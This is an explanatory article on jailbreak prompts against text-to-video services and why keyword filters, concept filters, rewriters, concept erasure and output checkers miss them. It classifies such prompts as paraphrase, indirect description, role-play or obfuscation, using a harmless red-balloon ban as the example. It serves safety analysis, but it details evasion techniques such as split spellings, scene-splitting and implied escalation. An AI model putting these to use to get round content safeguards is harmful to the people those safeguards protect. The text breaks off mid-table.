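# Types of jailbreak prompt against text-to-video models, and why safeguards miss them

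## How a text-to-video service handles a prompt and where it can refuse

A text-to-video model generates a video clip from a written description, called the prompt. Companies offer these models through websites, phone apps and programming interfaces. Most users deal only with the service a company has built around its model, which has rules about what it will make. The field changes quickly. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese hands-on review from November 2026, compared Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, and reported that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had just reached the top of two public rankings. OpenAI's Sora, whose safeguards are unusually well documented, has already closed.

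A jailbreak prompt is worded to get a service to produce content its rules ban. The user may paraphrase the request, describe the content indirectly, wrap it in role-play or obscure its written form. Whether any of these works depends on how the service handles the prompt, because it can refuse at several points between receiving the prompt and delivering the video, and it has different information at each. This section uses the example of an imaginary service that bans videos of red balloons.

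### What the rules cover

Miao, Zhu and colleagues drew up a broad list of banned content for *T2VSafetyBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) that they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. To compile the list, they studied the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and surveyed dozens of AI safety practitioners. The list has 14 categories in four groups.

| Group | Categories |
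|---|---|
| Content safety | Pornography; borderline pornography (sexual innuendo without nudity or sexual acts); violence; gore; disturbing content |
| Legal and rights-related | Public figures' likenesses used without permission; discrimination; political sensitivity; copyright and trademark infringement |
| Societal | Illegal activities; misinformation and falsehoods |
| Temporal | Sequential action; dynamic variation; coherent context |

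Each company decides what its service will refuse. For Veo, another of Google's video models, Google Cloud sorts refusals into twelve categories, including violence, hate, vulgar content and third-party content. Permission to depict children or prominent people depends partly on whether Google has put the customer's project on an approved list, so the service can refuse a prompt from one customer that it accepts from another.

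Some rules concern what people do with a clip afterwards. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied Sora's public launch, gives the example of a protest scene, which is ordinary material for a film but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. No check inside the service can detect this misuse, because the user adds the false claim later, outside the service. OpenAI wrote that preventing every misuse that depends on context would be neither practical nor advisable.

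The temporal group is specific to video. In sequential action, harmless frames add up to a harmful action. In dynamic variation, one thing turns into another, and the transformation is what makes the video offensive. In coherent context, the harmful meaning comes from combining elements that appear one after another. In one of the benchmark's examples, a billboard shows the first half of an obscenity and then the second. An earlier version of the benchmark, by Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), treated all three as a single category.

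A video can break the balloon ban even if every frame obeys it. For example, a clip might show a child holding a limp scrap of red rubber, then the child's puffed cheeks behind cupped hands, then a taut string running up out of the picture. No frame contains a red balloon, but anyone who watches the clip knows there was one, because viewers interpret each frame in light of the ones before it. Motion, cause and change exist only between frames, so a safeguard that checks frames one at a time can't detect them.

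### Checks on the words

Suppose a user asks the balloon service for a red balloon drifting over a fairground. The safeguard that needs the least computing is a keyword filter, which blocks prompts containing listed words or phrases. It is fast and its decisions are easy to explain, but it only matches strings of letters. It blocks this prompt, and it also blocks a request for a fairground with no red balloon in it, yet it lets through any prompt that avoids the listed strings. OpenAI kept such blocklists for Sora, drawing on its experience with the image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and on what testers and early users had found.

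A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the rules and the prompt and returns a verdict. Unlike a word list, it can take context into account. OpenAI customised a version of GPT to judge certain topics for Sora, including deceptive content and third-party material. Each call to the judge included uploaded images or video, the text prompt and the output, so it could flag a harmless picture and a harmless sentence that together broke a rule. These calls take time, but OpenAI pointed out that video generation takes a few seconds anyway, so the checks can run during that wait without delaying the user. Before any output exists, however, the judge has to predict what a different model will draw, and the two models may interpret the same sentence differently.

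Many services also use a language model to rewrite the prompt, usually to improve the video. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* explains that the tool adds visual description, camera movements, transcription and sound effects, because more detailed prompts give better videos. It is on by default for Veo 2, and developers can switch it off. A service can also use a rewriter as a safeguard, altering the request instead of refusing it, so that the balloon user gets a blue balloon or an empty sky. Sora's rewriter removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI added further rewrites for prompts that asked for the style of a living artist.

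Rewriting complicates every other check on text because the video model no longer receives the words the user typed. A filter placed before the rewriter does not check what the rewriter adds, such as a red balloon in a child's hand when the user asked only for a child at a fair. A filter placed after the rewriter checks the text that the video model receives. OpenAI's internal tests of Sora applied the input classifiers to the transformed prompts, which suggests that Sora's filter comes after the rewriter. Google Cloud's pages on the rewriter and the filters do not specify the order. Veo returns the rewritten text to the developer only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so developers cannot inspect the rewritten versions of longer prompts. Even a rewriter designed to make prompts safe can remove only what it recognises as banned.

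### Checks on the meaning

The video model cannot use text directly, so a text encoder, itself a neural network, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent its meaning. Miao and colleagues mention a well-known example, the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Texts that describe similar pictures tend to get similar vectors, even when they have few words in common.

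A concept filter judges a prompt by its estimated meaning, and it comes in two common forms. One is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that gives the prompt a score for each banned category. The other measures closeness. Engineers encode each banned concept as a vector *c*, encode the prompt as a vector *p*, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*p*, *c*) = (*p* · *c*) / (|*p*| |*c*|)

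The service refuses when this value exceeds a chosen threshold. The fairground prompt would score high against "red balloon", and so would many rewordings of it. A low threshold also blocks harmless prompts about similar things, such as red kites, while a high one lets through less direct descriptions of a balloon. Sora's main text filter was the classifier behind the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. It covered text, images and video, and OpenAI ran it on both prompts and outputs.

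A decision at this stage can also make later checks stricter. When OpenAI's classifier found that a text prompt referred to someone under 18, the service applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content in those checks, but did not necessarily refuse the prompt.

### Inside the model

A diffusion model generates the clip. *Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, describes the common design. Separate networks called autoencoders compress video and sound into a compact numerical form. In training, engineers add random noise to these compressed clips and teach another network to remove it. To make a new clip, the service starts from pure noise and applies that network repeatedly, guided by the prompt, until it has a compressed video that the autoencoders can turn back into pictures and sound. Sora worked on the same principle. It processed many frames at a time, which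 OpenAI credited with keeping a subject consistent even when it temporarily leaves the picture.

The model composes the sequence as a whole and has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out. Google notes in its report that a request for "a video of a civil conflict" could produce many different videos, including a gory one the user never asked for. Newer systems invent more. Google says in its developer guide to Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 that the model will by default try to produce several shots and build an interesting narrative from the prompt. Harm that the prompt does not state but that appears as the model continues the scene is called temporally emergent risk, and a check on the prompt can at best estimate how likely it is.

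Developers can try to limit what the model is able to generate, for example by filtering its training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material before training Sora, and Google filtered both captions and videos for Veo. Filtering reduces how much banned content the model is trained on, but the model may still be able to generate such content by combining other things it has learned. In the same way, a model trained without any videos of red balloons could still generate a red balloon if it had learned from other balloons and other red objects.

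In concept erasure, engineers change the finished model, or steer it as it runs, so that it no longer draws a given concept. Because the change is in the model, it does not depend on spotting a forbidden word, and it is one of the few safeguards that remain when people download a model and run it on their own machines, where they can leave out the filters. But erasure acts on the links between text and image that the engineers considered, so a prompt that describes the same picture another way, for instance by shape, material and colour, may still produce it. Erasing red balloons too aggressively could also make the model worse at drawing similar things, such as cherries.

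### Checks on the finished clip

An output checker is a classifier that inspects the generated frames before the user sees them. Its main advantage over earlier checks is that it works on the result, so if a frame contains a red balloon, it doesn't matter how the user asked for it. The disadvantage is that the service has already used computing power to generate a clip it may throw away.

Output checkers often inspect only a sample of a video's frames. OpenAI's classifiers scanned two frames per second of Sora's output for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. In a clip that runs at 24 frames per second, that is one frame in 12 or one in 24, so a checker can miss something visible only for an instant. Scanning more frames would fix this, though it would take more computation. It would not help with the example of the child, the puffed cheeks and the string, because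 each frame is harmless on its own. To catch that, a checker must examine many frames together or work from a description of the whole scene.

A filter that checks the video may also need the prompt. When Google's developers tested Veo 3, they used a classifier that assessed the caption and video together, because a caption and a video that are each harmless can be harmful in combination. Their example was a caption about a pig attached to footage of a person from a marginalised group.

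Users can sometimes tell which stage blocked their request. On Veo, according to Google Cloud, a blocked prompt produces an error message, while a blocked output leaves the user with fewer videos than they requested. Clips that pass every check carry marks of their origin. Sora attached a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID. These marks help people identify a clip as AI-made but do not prevent anyone from making it.

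### What companies have published, and what they have not

OpenAI's system card for Sora remains a good example of a full stack, though it dates from December 2024. It describes the layers and reports how they performed on about 200 prompts for nudity and suggestive content that should have been blocked. Input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the system as a whole stopped 97.59%. The difference is less than one prompt in 200, so the output layer contributed almost nothing measurable on this test. The prompts that got past the input checks may also have led to clips that were hard to classify, but with only five or six such prompts, the result could as easily be chance.

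According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2's safeguards also checked audio transcripts and written descriptions of scenes. The transcripts were needed because Sora 2 generated speech, and the descriptions were useful because they can record an action that no still frame shows. A new monitor, a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies, checked the finished video in order to block violations when users had got round the input checks. Sora 2 also refused some requests that Sora had softened by rewriting. It did not support text-to-video generation of public figures at launch, and OpenAI later said in a safety note that the service blocked prompts meant to imitate living artists, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

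To test this stack, OpenAI took thousands of adversarial prompts from its testers, ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse, and measured the share of unsafe videos that the safeguards caught. It ranged from 95.10% for violence and gore to 99.70% for self-harm. OpenAI also measured the share of harmless videos that the safeguards let through. This was lowest for self-harm, at 94.60%, so the category with the highest catch rate also had about one in 19 harmless videos blocked. These are OpenAI's own figures on its own prompts, and they do not measure how well the safeguards worked against wordings that users thought of later.

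Nobody can now check them against the live app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24, 2026 as the end of developer access. The company's newer documents cover still images, where the design has moved in the same direction. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 can refuse a request before it reaches the image system, and that a safety reasoning model then checks both the inputs and the final picture. For the preceding version, Images 2.0, OpenAI separately counts the violating images that only the prompt layer caught, the total that either layer caught, and those that both missed. The same counts would be valuable for video because they show whether a second layer catches anything the first missed.

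Google has published less detail about its current video system. The model card for the original release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), mentions automated and human adversarial testing. For safeguards on the running service, it mentions only "advanced production filters" and SynthID, and it gives no error rates. The developer guide to version 1.1 adds that filters apply to both prompts and generated video, and that they vary by region. The Veo 3 report states that mitigations reduced violations, but not by how much. For the architecture of Veo 3.1 Lite, a newer variant, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card.

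Several parts of these pipelines remain undisclosed. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes its blocklists or classifier thresholds, which is understandable, since both would help people evade the checks. The written description of Veo 3 does not identify its text encoder. OpenAI does not say how many frames Sora 2's reasoning monitor took in at once, which determines whether it could detect a violation spread over time. Neither the Sora cards nor the Veo 3 report mentions concept erasure, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models' refusals rested entirely on the checks around them. Anyone testing such a service from outside sees only the prompt and the resulting clip or refusal, and has to infer what happened in between.

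## The four types of prompt and how to tell them apart

Jailbreak prompts fall into four types: paraphrase, indirect description, role-play and obfuscation. They differ in what the user changed in the plain request and what they kept, so someone testing a service from outside can compare a prompt with the request behind it, even though they can't inspect the filters. The type doesn't depend on what the user wants to see. A user might paraphrase a request for gore, for a company's logo or, on the imaginary service from the previous section, for a red balloon. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for chatbots. It calls the kind of harm a hazard and the means of producing it an attack, and any attack can target any hazard.

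### What each type changes and keeps

Suppose the service refuses the prompt "A red balloon drifts over a fairground." The user could try again in any of these ways.

| Type | What the user changes | What the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The words | The stated meaning | "A crimson balloon floats above a funfair." |
| Indirect description | Whether the prompt states the banned thing | The picture that the model is likely to produce | "A child at a fair lets go of a string, and something round, shiny and tomato-coloured rises into the sky." |
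| Role-play | The apparent speaker, setting or purpose | The request itself | "For a school lesson on helium, show a red balloon rising over a fairground." |
| Obfuscation | The written form | The request, provided the model can decode it | "A r-e-d b-a-l-l-o-o-n drifts over a fairground." |

Any reader would recognize the paraphrase as a request for a red balloon, because the user has replaced some words but kept the meaning. In the indirect description, no phrase refers to a balloon, so the model has to infer what is rising into the sky.

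Image generators can draw things that a prompt describes but doesn't name quite well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied what they called implicit prompts, which hint at a target without mentioning it. For their harmless examples, they had GPT-4 describe landmarks, logos, foods and other familiar things by their main attributes, leaving out the names. One prompt gave the Eiffel Tower's country, its iron lattice and its association with romance, and DALL·E 3 drew the tower from these clues and what it had learned in training.

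Role-play needs a broader definition for video than for chatbots. The documentation for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for attacks on language models, limits role-play to telling the system to act as a persona without the usual restrictions, or treating it as having human emotions, thoughts or opinions. A video model has no persona to replace, although the language models that check and rewrite its prompts might respond to such an instruction. In a video prompt, the user is more likely to claim a purpose or setting that makes the content seem acceptable, such as a lesson, an artwork or a piece of fiction. "A cinematic shot of a red balloon" isn't role-play, because it describes how the clip should look and gives no reason for making it.

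Obfuscation covers changes to spelling, spacing, encoding and language. The most extreme examples are nonsense strings that a program finds by trial and error. They mean nothing to a human reader, but the text encoder converts them into numbers close to those for the banned concept.

You can classify most new prompts by what a reader would have to do to recover the plain request. A prompt is obfuscation if the reader would have to decode the text, and role-play if they would have to delete a claimed speaker, setting or purpose. It is paraphrase if they would only have to swap unusual words for ordinary ones, and indirect description if they would have to name something the prompt never states.

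Working in that order helps because a reader can't judge what a prompt means before decoding it, and a long story can distract from a request stated plainly in the middle. Nonsense strings are an exception because a reader can't decode them, but can identify them by the fact that they are unreadable.

### Indirect description over time

Video allows two forms of indirect description that a single picture doesn't. In scene-splitting, the user describes several harmless scenes, which the viewer combines to get the banned meaning. The clip in the previous section, with its scrap of red rubber, puffed cheeks and taut string, could come from such a prompt. A comic strip can also split a story this way, but a checker receives all its panels in one image.

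The other form is implied escalation, in which the user describes the start of an event and leaves the model to continue it. A prompt might read, "A clown at a birthday party puts a limp piece of red rubber to his lips and starts to blow." An image generator can draw just that moment, but a video model has to show what happens next, probably a red balloon. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence study, gives the example of two men arguing in a car park. The prompt mentions no violence, but a video model may turn the argument into a fight because that makes a coherent story. This is the temporally emergent risk described in the previous section.

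These two forms hide the banned content in different places. With implied escalation, it is missing from the prompt but may be obvious in the later frames. With scene-splitting, it is missing from every individual frame, even if the prompt describes each scene in full. The difference affects what counts as a jailbreak. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, another defence study, define a successful attack by two conditions on a prompt *x* and the frames *v*ₜ of the resulting video:

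D(*x*) ≤ τ_D, and R(*v*ₜ) ≥ τ_R for at least one frame *t*

D is the text filter's score for the prompt, R measures the safety risk in a single frame, and τ_D and τ_R are thresholds. The clown's finished balloon satisfies the second condition, but the split-scene clip doesn't, so the clip would count as safe under this definition. Liang and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the paper that harm can be spread across separate moments, and designed their own detector to look for it, but their formula doesn't account for such harm.

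Zou and colleagues add a test for stretches of video, S_dyn(*v*ₜ₁:ₜ₂), which equals 1 if the frames from *t*₁ to *t*₂ are unsafe when taken together. A stretch can be a single frame, so the test can cover both forms. But they present it as the formal version of temporally emergent risk, which by their definition comes from prompts that contain no harm. A prompt can also openly describe a harmful sequence whose frames are each harmless on their own. The test would mark that sequence as unsafe, even though a check on the prompt could have caught it.

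Miao and colleagues define the three temporal categories in T2VSafetyBench by what the finished video shows, so these categories don't determine the type of prompt either. "A red ball turns into a red balloon" belongs in the benchmark's dynamic variation category, but on the balloon service it is a plain request.

Implied escalation can also happen by accident. Someone who asks for a video of an argument in a car park may want only an argument. The same prompt can therefore be a jailbreak from one user and an innocent request from another, and you can't tell which from its wording.

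### Hard cases

A euphemism is a paraphrase if people commonly use it for the banned thing, and an indirect description if it literally means something else and works only through resemblance or context, like "a small red moon on a string". Once everyone understands a euphemism, it becomes an ordinary synonym and so counts as paraphrase. The boundary also varies between readers. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that what seems implicit depends on culture and social background, and that the field had no rigorous definition in 2024.

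For violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful content, Yang and colleagues collected prompts from Lexica, a website of prompts written by real users of image generators. They removed every prompt that contained a banned word and treated the rest as implicit. That filter would keep misspelled or paraphrased requests as readily as indirect ones, so these prompts don't isolate indirect description as the landmark prompts do.

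Translation fits better under obfuscation than under paraphrase. It looks like paraphrase because it changes every word and keeps the meaning, but a translation program can reverse the change without any knowledge of what the service bans. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts translation into less common languages in the same broad group as encodings and altered characters. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video models that accept a starting picture as well as text, treats translation into Chinese as a separate jailbreak method.

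Translation preserves the request only if the model understands the other language. Ma and colleagues tested translated prompts on three models and two categories of harm, and in five of the six comparisons the translated prompts scored lower for how well the video matched the text. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to extract meaning from text. A Chinese speaker who asks for a prohibited video in Chinese is making a plain request, not a jailbreak attempt, and a filter that works in Chinese should refuse it.

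Artistic framing is role-play if the prompt still names the banned thing. Without its artistic framing, "an oil painting of a red balloon, for my exhibition" is still a request for a red balloon. But "animate Banksy's famous picture of a girl at a wall" is indirect description, because the user never mentions the red balloon and relies on the model's training to supply it. Artistic framing can also change the content itself. If a service bans realistic footage of balloons but allows paintings of them, the request for an oil painting breaks no rule. Educational framing can also be hard to judge, since a real physics teacher could send the helium prompt word for word, and the wording doesn't show whether the user made up the stated purpose.

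Users can split a request in several ways, and these belong to different types. Breaking a word into pieces, which NIST calls payload splitting, is obfuscation. Dividing an event into harmless scenes within one prompt is indirect description. Users can also spread a request over several messages, for instance by asking for a white balloon and then for a different colour, which researchers call gradual escalation. The four types describe single prompts, so gradual escalation doesn't fit any of them exactly. It most resembles indirect description, because the last message leaves out something that the earlier output supplies.

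An uploaded picture can also supply the missing part. On the balloon service, a user might upload a photo of a white balloon and write "the round object slowly turns red". Neither the text nor the photo alone indicates a red balloon. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem, using 392 pairs of text and starting picture and aiming for pictures that would be harmless without the accompanying text. Strictly, these cases lie outside text-to-video generation, but a filter that checks only the text faces much the same difficulty as it does with indirect description.

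Many prompts mix types. "For a school lesson on helium, show a r-e-d b-a-l-l-o-o-n" combines role-play with obfuscation. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats from generative AI, says that its five categories overlap and that practical attacks often combine them. It sorts each attack by its dominant strategy. Maple and colleagues use a stricter rule and assign every attack to exactly one mechanism. This prevents double counting and makes it easier to compare results between releases of the benchmark. However, a single label hides the other changes, which may also have helped the prompt get past the safeguards.

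A tester with access to the service can find the dominant change by removing each change in turn. If the service refuses the school lesson with normal spelling but accepts the hyphenated "balloon" without the lesson, the hyphens made the difference. If either change works alone, or if only the combination works, the tester should record both. The result may differ on another service, such as one that removes stray hyphens before checking a prompt, where only the lesson could still have an effect.

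### How published classifications compare

No published classification of these prompts is standard. Researchers classify the same prompts for different purposes, and most of their schemes were made for chatbots. Maple and colleagues complain that existing catalogues lack rules for deciding which category an attack belongs in, which makes it hard to check what a benchmark covers.

*Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreak categories separately for text models and image generators. The text list has five categories, including fictional role-play and expert impersonation. The image list has only two, obfuscation and gradual escalation. The obfuscation category is broad enough to include both altered spelling and replacing a word with one for something that looks similar but means something different. The second of these is indirect description under the definitions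 above.

Role-play may still work on image generators, even though the image list omits it. Nine months later, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added artistic, educational and lifestyle framing, all for image generators. Lifestyle framing places the banned element in a long description of, say, a fashion shoot. It counts as role-play if the prompt names the element and as indirect description if the prompt only suggests it. This scheme isn't settled either. The paper's abstract and main taxonomy each list five categories, but the abstract includes "material substitution" where the taxonomy has encoding and obfuscation.

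Zou and colleagues say the attacks in their video tests cover prompt perturbation, intent decomposition and structural manipulation. Perturbation mostly corresponds to obfuscation, and decomposition to indirect description. Structural manipulation is harder to place. When discussing their results, they instead divide the same attacks into those that target semantic content, prompt structure and temporal dynamics. They give one attack method as an example of perturbation in one paragraph and of prompt structure in the next.

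NIST groups techniques by why they work on a language model. It puts role-play under "competing objectives", because role-play sets the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. It puts synonyms, encodings, split words and translations under "mismatched generalization", which covers inputs that the model can understand but that its safety training didn't prepare it for. Paraphrase and obfuscation therefore fall in the same group. That makes sense for explaining failures in a language model, but it is less useful for choosing a filter, since a spelling corrector might restore a disguised word but do nothing about a synonym.

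Maple and colleagues' scheme is the most elaborate, with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, but it covers only text prompts that produce text. *SoK* (2026), a study that compares classifications of prompt attacks, splits one of Maple's categories to match it to its own scheme, because the category contains both character edits and rewording. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, has seven families, based partly on attacks collected in a red-teaming challenge, where participants try to break a model's safeguards. Only two of these families correspond closely to the types used here.

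The table gives the closest matches. A dash means the scheme has no separate category for that type, although its other categories may include such prompts.

| Scheme | Paraphrase | Indirect description | Role-play | Obfuscation | Outside the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2025, text models | – | Implication chaining | Fictional role-play; expert impersonation | Encoding and obfuscation | Gradual escalation |
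| Mustafa and colleagues, 2025, image generators | Some word substitution, under obfuscation | Look-alike substitution, under obfuscation | – | Encoding and obfuscation | Gradual escalation |
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2026, image generators | – | Ambiguous action substitution; material substitution | Artistic, educational and lifestyle framing | Encoding and obfuscation | – |
| Zou and colleagues, video models | – | Decomposition; structural manipulation that uses time | – | Perturbation | – |
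| Maple and colleagues, text models | Rewording, grouped with character edits | – | Role-play and templates; context framing and deception | Character edits; fragment assembly | Wrappers and schemas; automated search |
| NIST, mainly language models | Synonym swapping | – | Role-play | Encoding; character changes; payload splitting; translation | Instructions on how to begin or style the answer; suppression of refusals |
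| Microsoft, language models | – | – | Role-play, limited to the system's persona | Encoding attacks | Attempts to change system rules; mock conversations |
| *Guarding the Guardrails*, language models | – | – | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Encoding and obfuscation | Privilege escalation; persuasion; cognitive overload; goal conflicts; data poisoning |

Researchers define the categories differently, so results reported under the same name can cover different prompts. A success rate for "obfuscation" in the 2025 image scheme could combine misspellings with indirect descriptions, while Microsoft's encoding category would exclude most indirect descriptions. Comparing such figures requires checking which prompts went into them.

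All three schemes for image and video models include indirect description, but only one of the five written mainly for language models does. One likely reason is that a chatbot user who wants forbidden information usually has to identify it somehow, while someone who wants a picture can describe what it looks like. A safeguard team that borrows its test categories from chatbot research could therefore leave out indirect description, the type that depends most on a video model's ability to fill in a scene.

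## Theory: why word filters and concept filters miss each type

Every check on a prompt depends on some feature of the prompt, such as its letters or its closeness to a banned concept. A user who changes that feature but still describes the same video gets past the check. The four types of jailbreak prompt change different features, so they work against different safeguards.

### Keyword filters

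*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a computer can apply a list of banned phrases without error, in a single pass through the text. The paper analyses the outputs of language models, but the same holds for prompts. The rule can include a little context, for example by blocking "balloon" unless the next word is "payment". The problem is the choice of rule, because the balloon service wants to ban a picture but its list bans only some of the wordings that can produce it.

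A word filter's finite list can't cover every possible wording of a prompt. Even one word can be written in many ways. "Balloon" has seven letters, so it has six gaps between letters. If each gap can hold a hyphen or nothing, there are 2⁶ = 64 spellings, and if it can also hold a space or a full stop, there are 4⁶ = 4,096. A filter can reduce all of these to one by deleting spaces and punctuation before matching, but it will then also find banned words that run across two innocent ones. Deleting characters doesn't catch paraphrases. Engineers can add "crimson" and "scarlet" to the list, but they have to think of every synonym, and the user needs only one that they missed.

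A longer list of blocked words hardly helps against indirect description. The earlier prompt about a child's string and something round, shiny and tomato-coloured contains only ordinary words. Blocking "string" would also block prompts about guitars and parcels. Blocking the whole combination of words would stop this prompt but not other descriptions of the same scene.

Role-play does not help the user here. The request for a school lesson on helium still contains "red balloon", so the filter blocks it whatever the stated purpose.

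### Concept filters and the threshold problem

A concept filter should catch many paraphrases, but harmless prompts can also score high. Suppose, with invented figures, that the balloon service refuses any prompt whose similarity to "red balloon" exceeds 0.80. The plain request scores 0.91 and is refused. The paraphrase "A crimson balloon floats above a funfair" scores 0.78 and gets through, as does the harmless "A red kite drifts over a fairground" at 0.79. If engineers lower the threshold enough to catch the paraphrase, the filter will also refuse the kite prompt.

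| Threshold | Plain request (0.91) | Paraphrase (0.78) | Red kite (0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.785 | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| 0.77 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase also blocks the kite. In general, a threshold can separate the two groups only if the lowest-scoring banned prompt scores higher than the highest-scoring harmless one:

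min *s*(banned) > max *s*(harmless)

The same condition applies to a classifier's scores.

The kite prompt can outscore the paraphrase because the similarity measure compares whole prompts. It shares its colour, movement and setting with many prompts about red balloons, and lacks only the balloon. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Latent Guard*, which presents a concept filter for image generators. They write that ordinary text encoders do not suit the task well because the other words in a prompt also affect its vector. Their filter therefore computes a separate vector of the prompt for each banned concept, giving more weight to the words related to that concept. They trained it on pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", which differ only in the banned element. The balloon service could train a filter in the same way on pairs such as "a child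 holding a red balloon" and "a child holding a red kite".

Training of this kind could push the kite's score well below the paraphrase's, and a threshold between them would then work. The example therefore shows only that moving the threshold can't help when the scores are in the wrong order, not that concept filters must fail.

Whether any set of vectors could put every prompt in the right order is a harder question. The closest mathematical result comes from research on search engines, where a query's vector picks out documents much as a banned concept's vector picks out prompts. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need if some query must exist for every possible group of *k* documents out of *n*. They required each chosen document to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, and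 proved that

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups and *d* is the number of dimensions. Each group needs its own query, the queries have to lie some distance apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many. With a score gap of 0.2, picking out any 1,000 documents from a million takes at least 3,296 dimensions. The largest vectors in research use have about 4,096.

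The theorem applies to safety filters only by analogy. A service needs a few dozen bans at most, rather than a ban for every conceivable group of prompts, and these bans mostly follow meanings that encoders already represent. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) points out that such a bound does not explain why low-dimensional models do so well in practice. The theorem gives some reason to doubt that one fixed set of vectors could enforce every rule a company might write, but it doesn't make the confusion between kites and crimson balloons inevitable.

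Indirect description is harder for a concept filter to catch than paraphrase. "Round", "shiny" and "tomato-coloured" each have other associations, so the encoder may place the prompt nearer to fruit or fairground rides than to balloons. Role-play can also lower the score, because the lesson on helium adds words unrelated to a red balloon. For obfuscation, the result depends on whether the encoder can interpret the altered text.

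### Concept erasure

Concept erasure doesn't rely on a filter, but descriptions can get around it too. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which developers completely remove the concept of a tiger from a language model. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to deal with zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. If a user describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers who use erasure still need filters, though they expected filters to have limits too.

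This argument concerns language models, which can learn a new definition from a prompt. A video model may have to do even less, since it only needs to depict the listed features together.

Experiments on image generators fit this account. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of erasing everyday objects from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. After a broad category such as "vehicle" was erased, prompts for "a car" or "a red car" still produced it in more than 80% of cases across six categories. The model could still draw vehicles, but fewer prompts produced them. Erasing "red car" also affected pictures of red buses. By one automatic check, accuracy on the concepts the model was supposed to keep fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method, and the concepts closest to the erased one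 suffered most. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also reports that erasure suppressed similar, untargeted concepts. This is the kite problem again, but here the mistake damages the model instead of blocking a prompt.

How thoroughly a method erases a concept depends partly on what it changes. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguished avoidance from destruction. Avoidance steers the model away from a concept when a prompt asks for it, but leaves the model able to draw it. Destruction makes the model less likely to draw the concept, whatever the input. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, a method called UCE seemed to work, with the erased concept appearing in only 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts. The figure rose to 71.2% when a program searched for an input that would bring the concept back. For STEREO, which behaved more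 like destruction, the figures were 0% and 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.8%, against 75.0% for UCE.

Removing a concept from video also requires choosing where and when to intervene. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a concept forms gradually as the model removes noise, and in different parts of different frames, so a fixed intervention may miss it or damage something else. The paper also warns that erasure trained only on explicit prompts could fail when a user paraphrases or implies the concept, so its training data includes indirect expressions.

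Even then, the wording of the prompt matters. CleanVideo sets the strength of its intervention by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the developing picture, the stage of generation and the text. If the first two are 0.9 but an unfamiliar description gives a text value of 0.1, the result is only about 0.08. Multiplying protects harmless videos, because the intervention is strong only when all three numbers are high, but it could also let an indirect description through.

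Another approach is to find the concept inside the model and suppress it. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) compared a video model's internal activity on five pairs of inputs, with and without an unwanted concept. They used the average difference as a direction representing the concept, and altered the model to suppress activity along it. They noted that this direction can overlap with those of harmless concepts, and refined it to reduce the overlap. In principle, the method could stop an indirect description that contains none of the expected words, as long as the model's internal activity for the tomato-coloured object points along the "red balloon" direction. It does little if the model builds the object from roundness, shine and colour without using that direction.

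### The mismatch argument

A jailbreak prompt works only if the filter fails to connect it with the banned content and the generator succeeds. Each of them can make or miss that connection, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Generator would draw a red balloon | Generator would draw something else |
|---|---|---|
| Filter recognises a request for a red balloon | The service blocks a banned video | The service blocks a harmless video |
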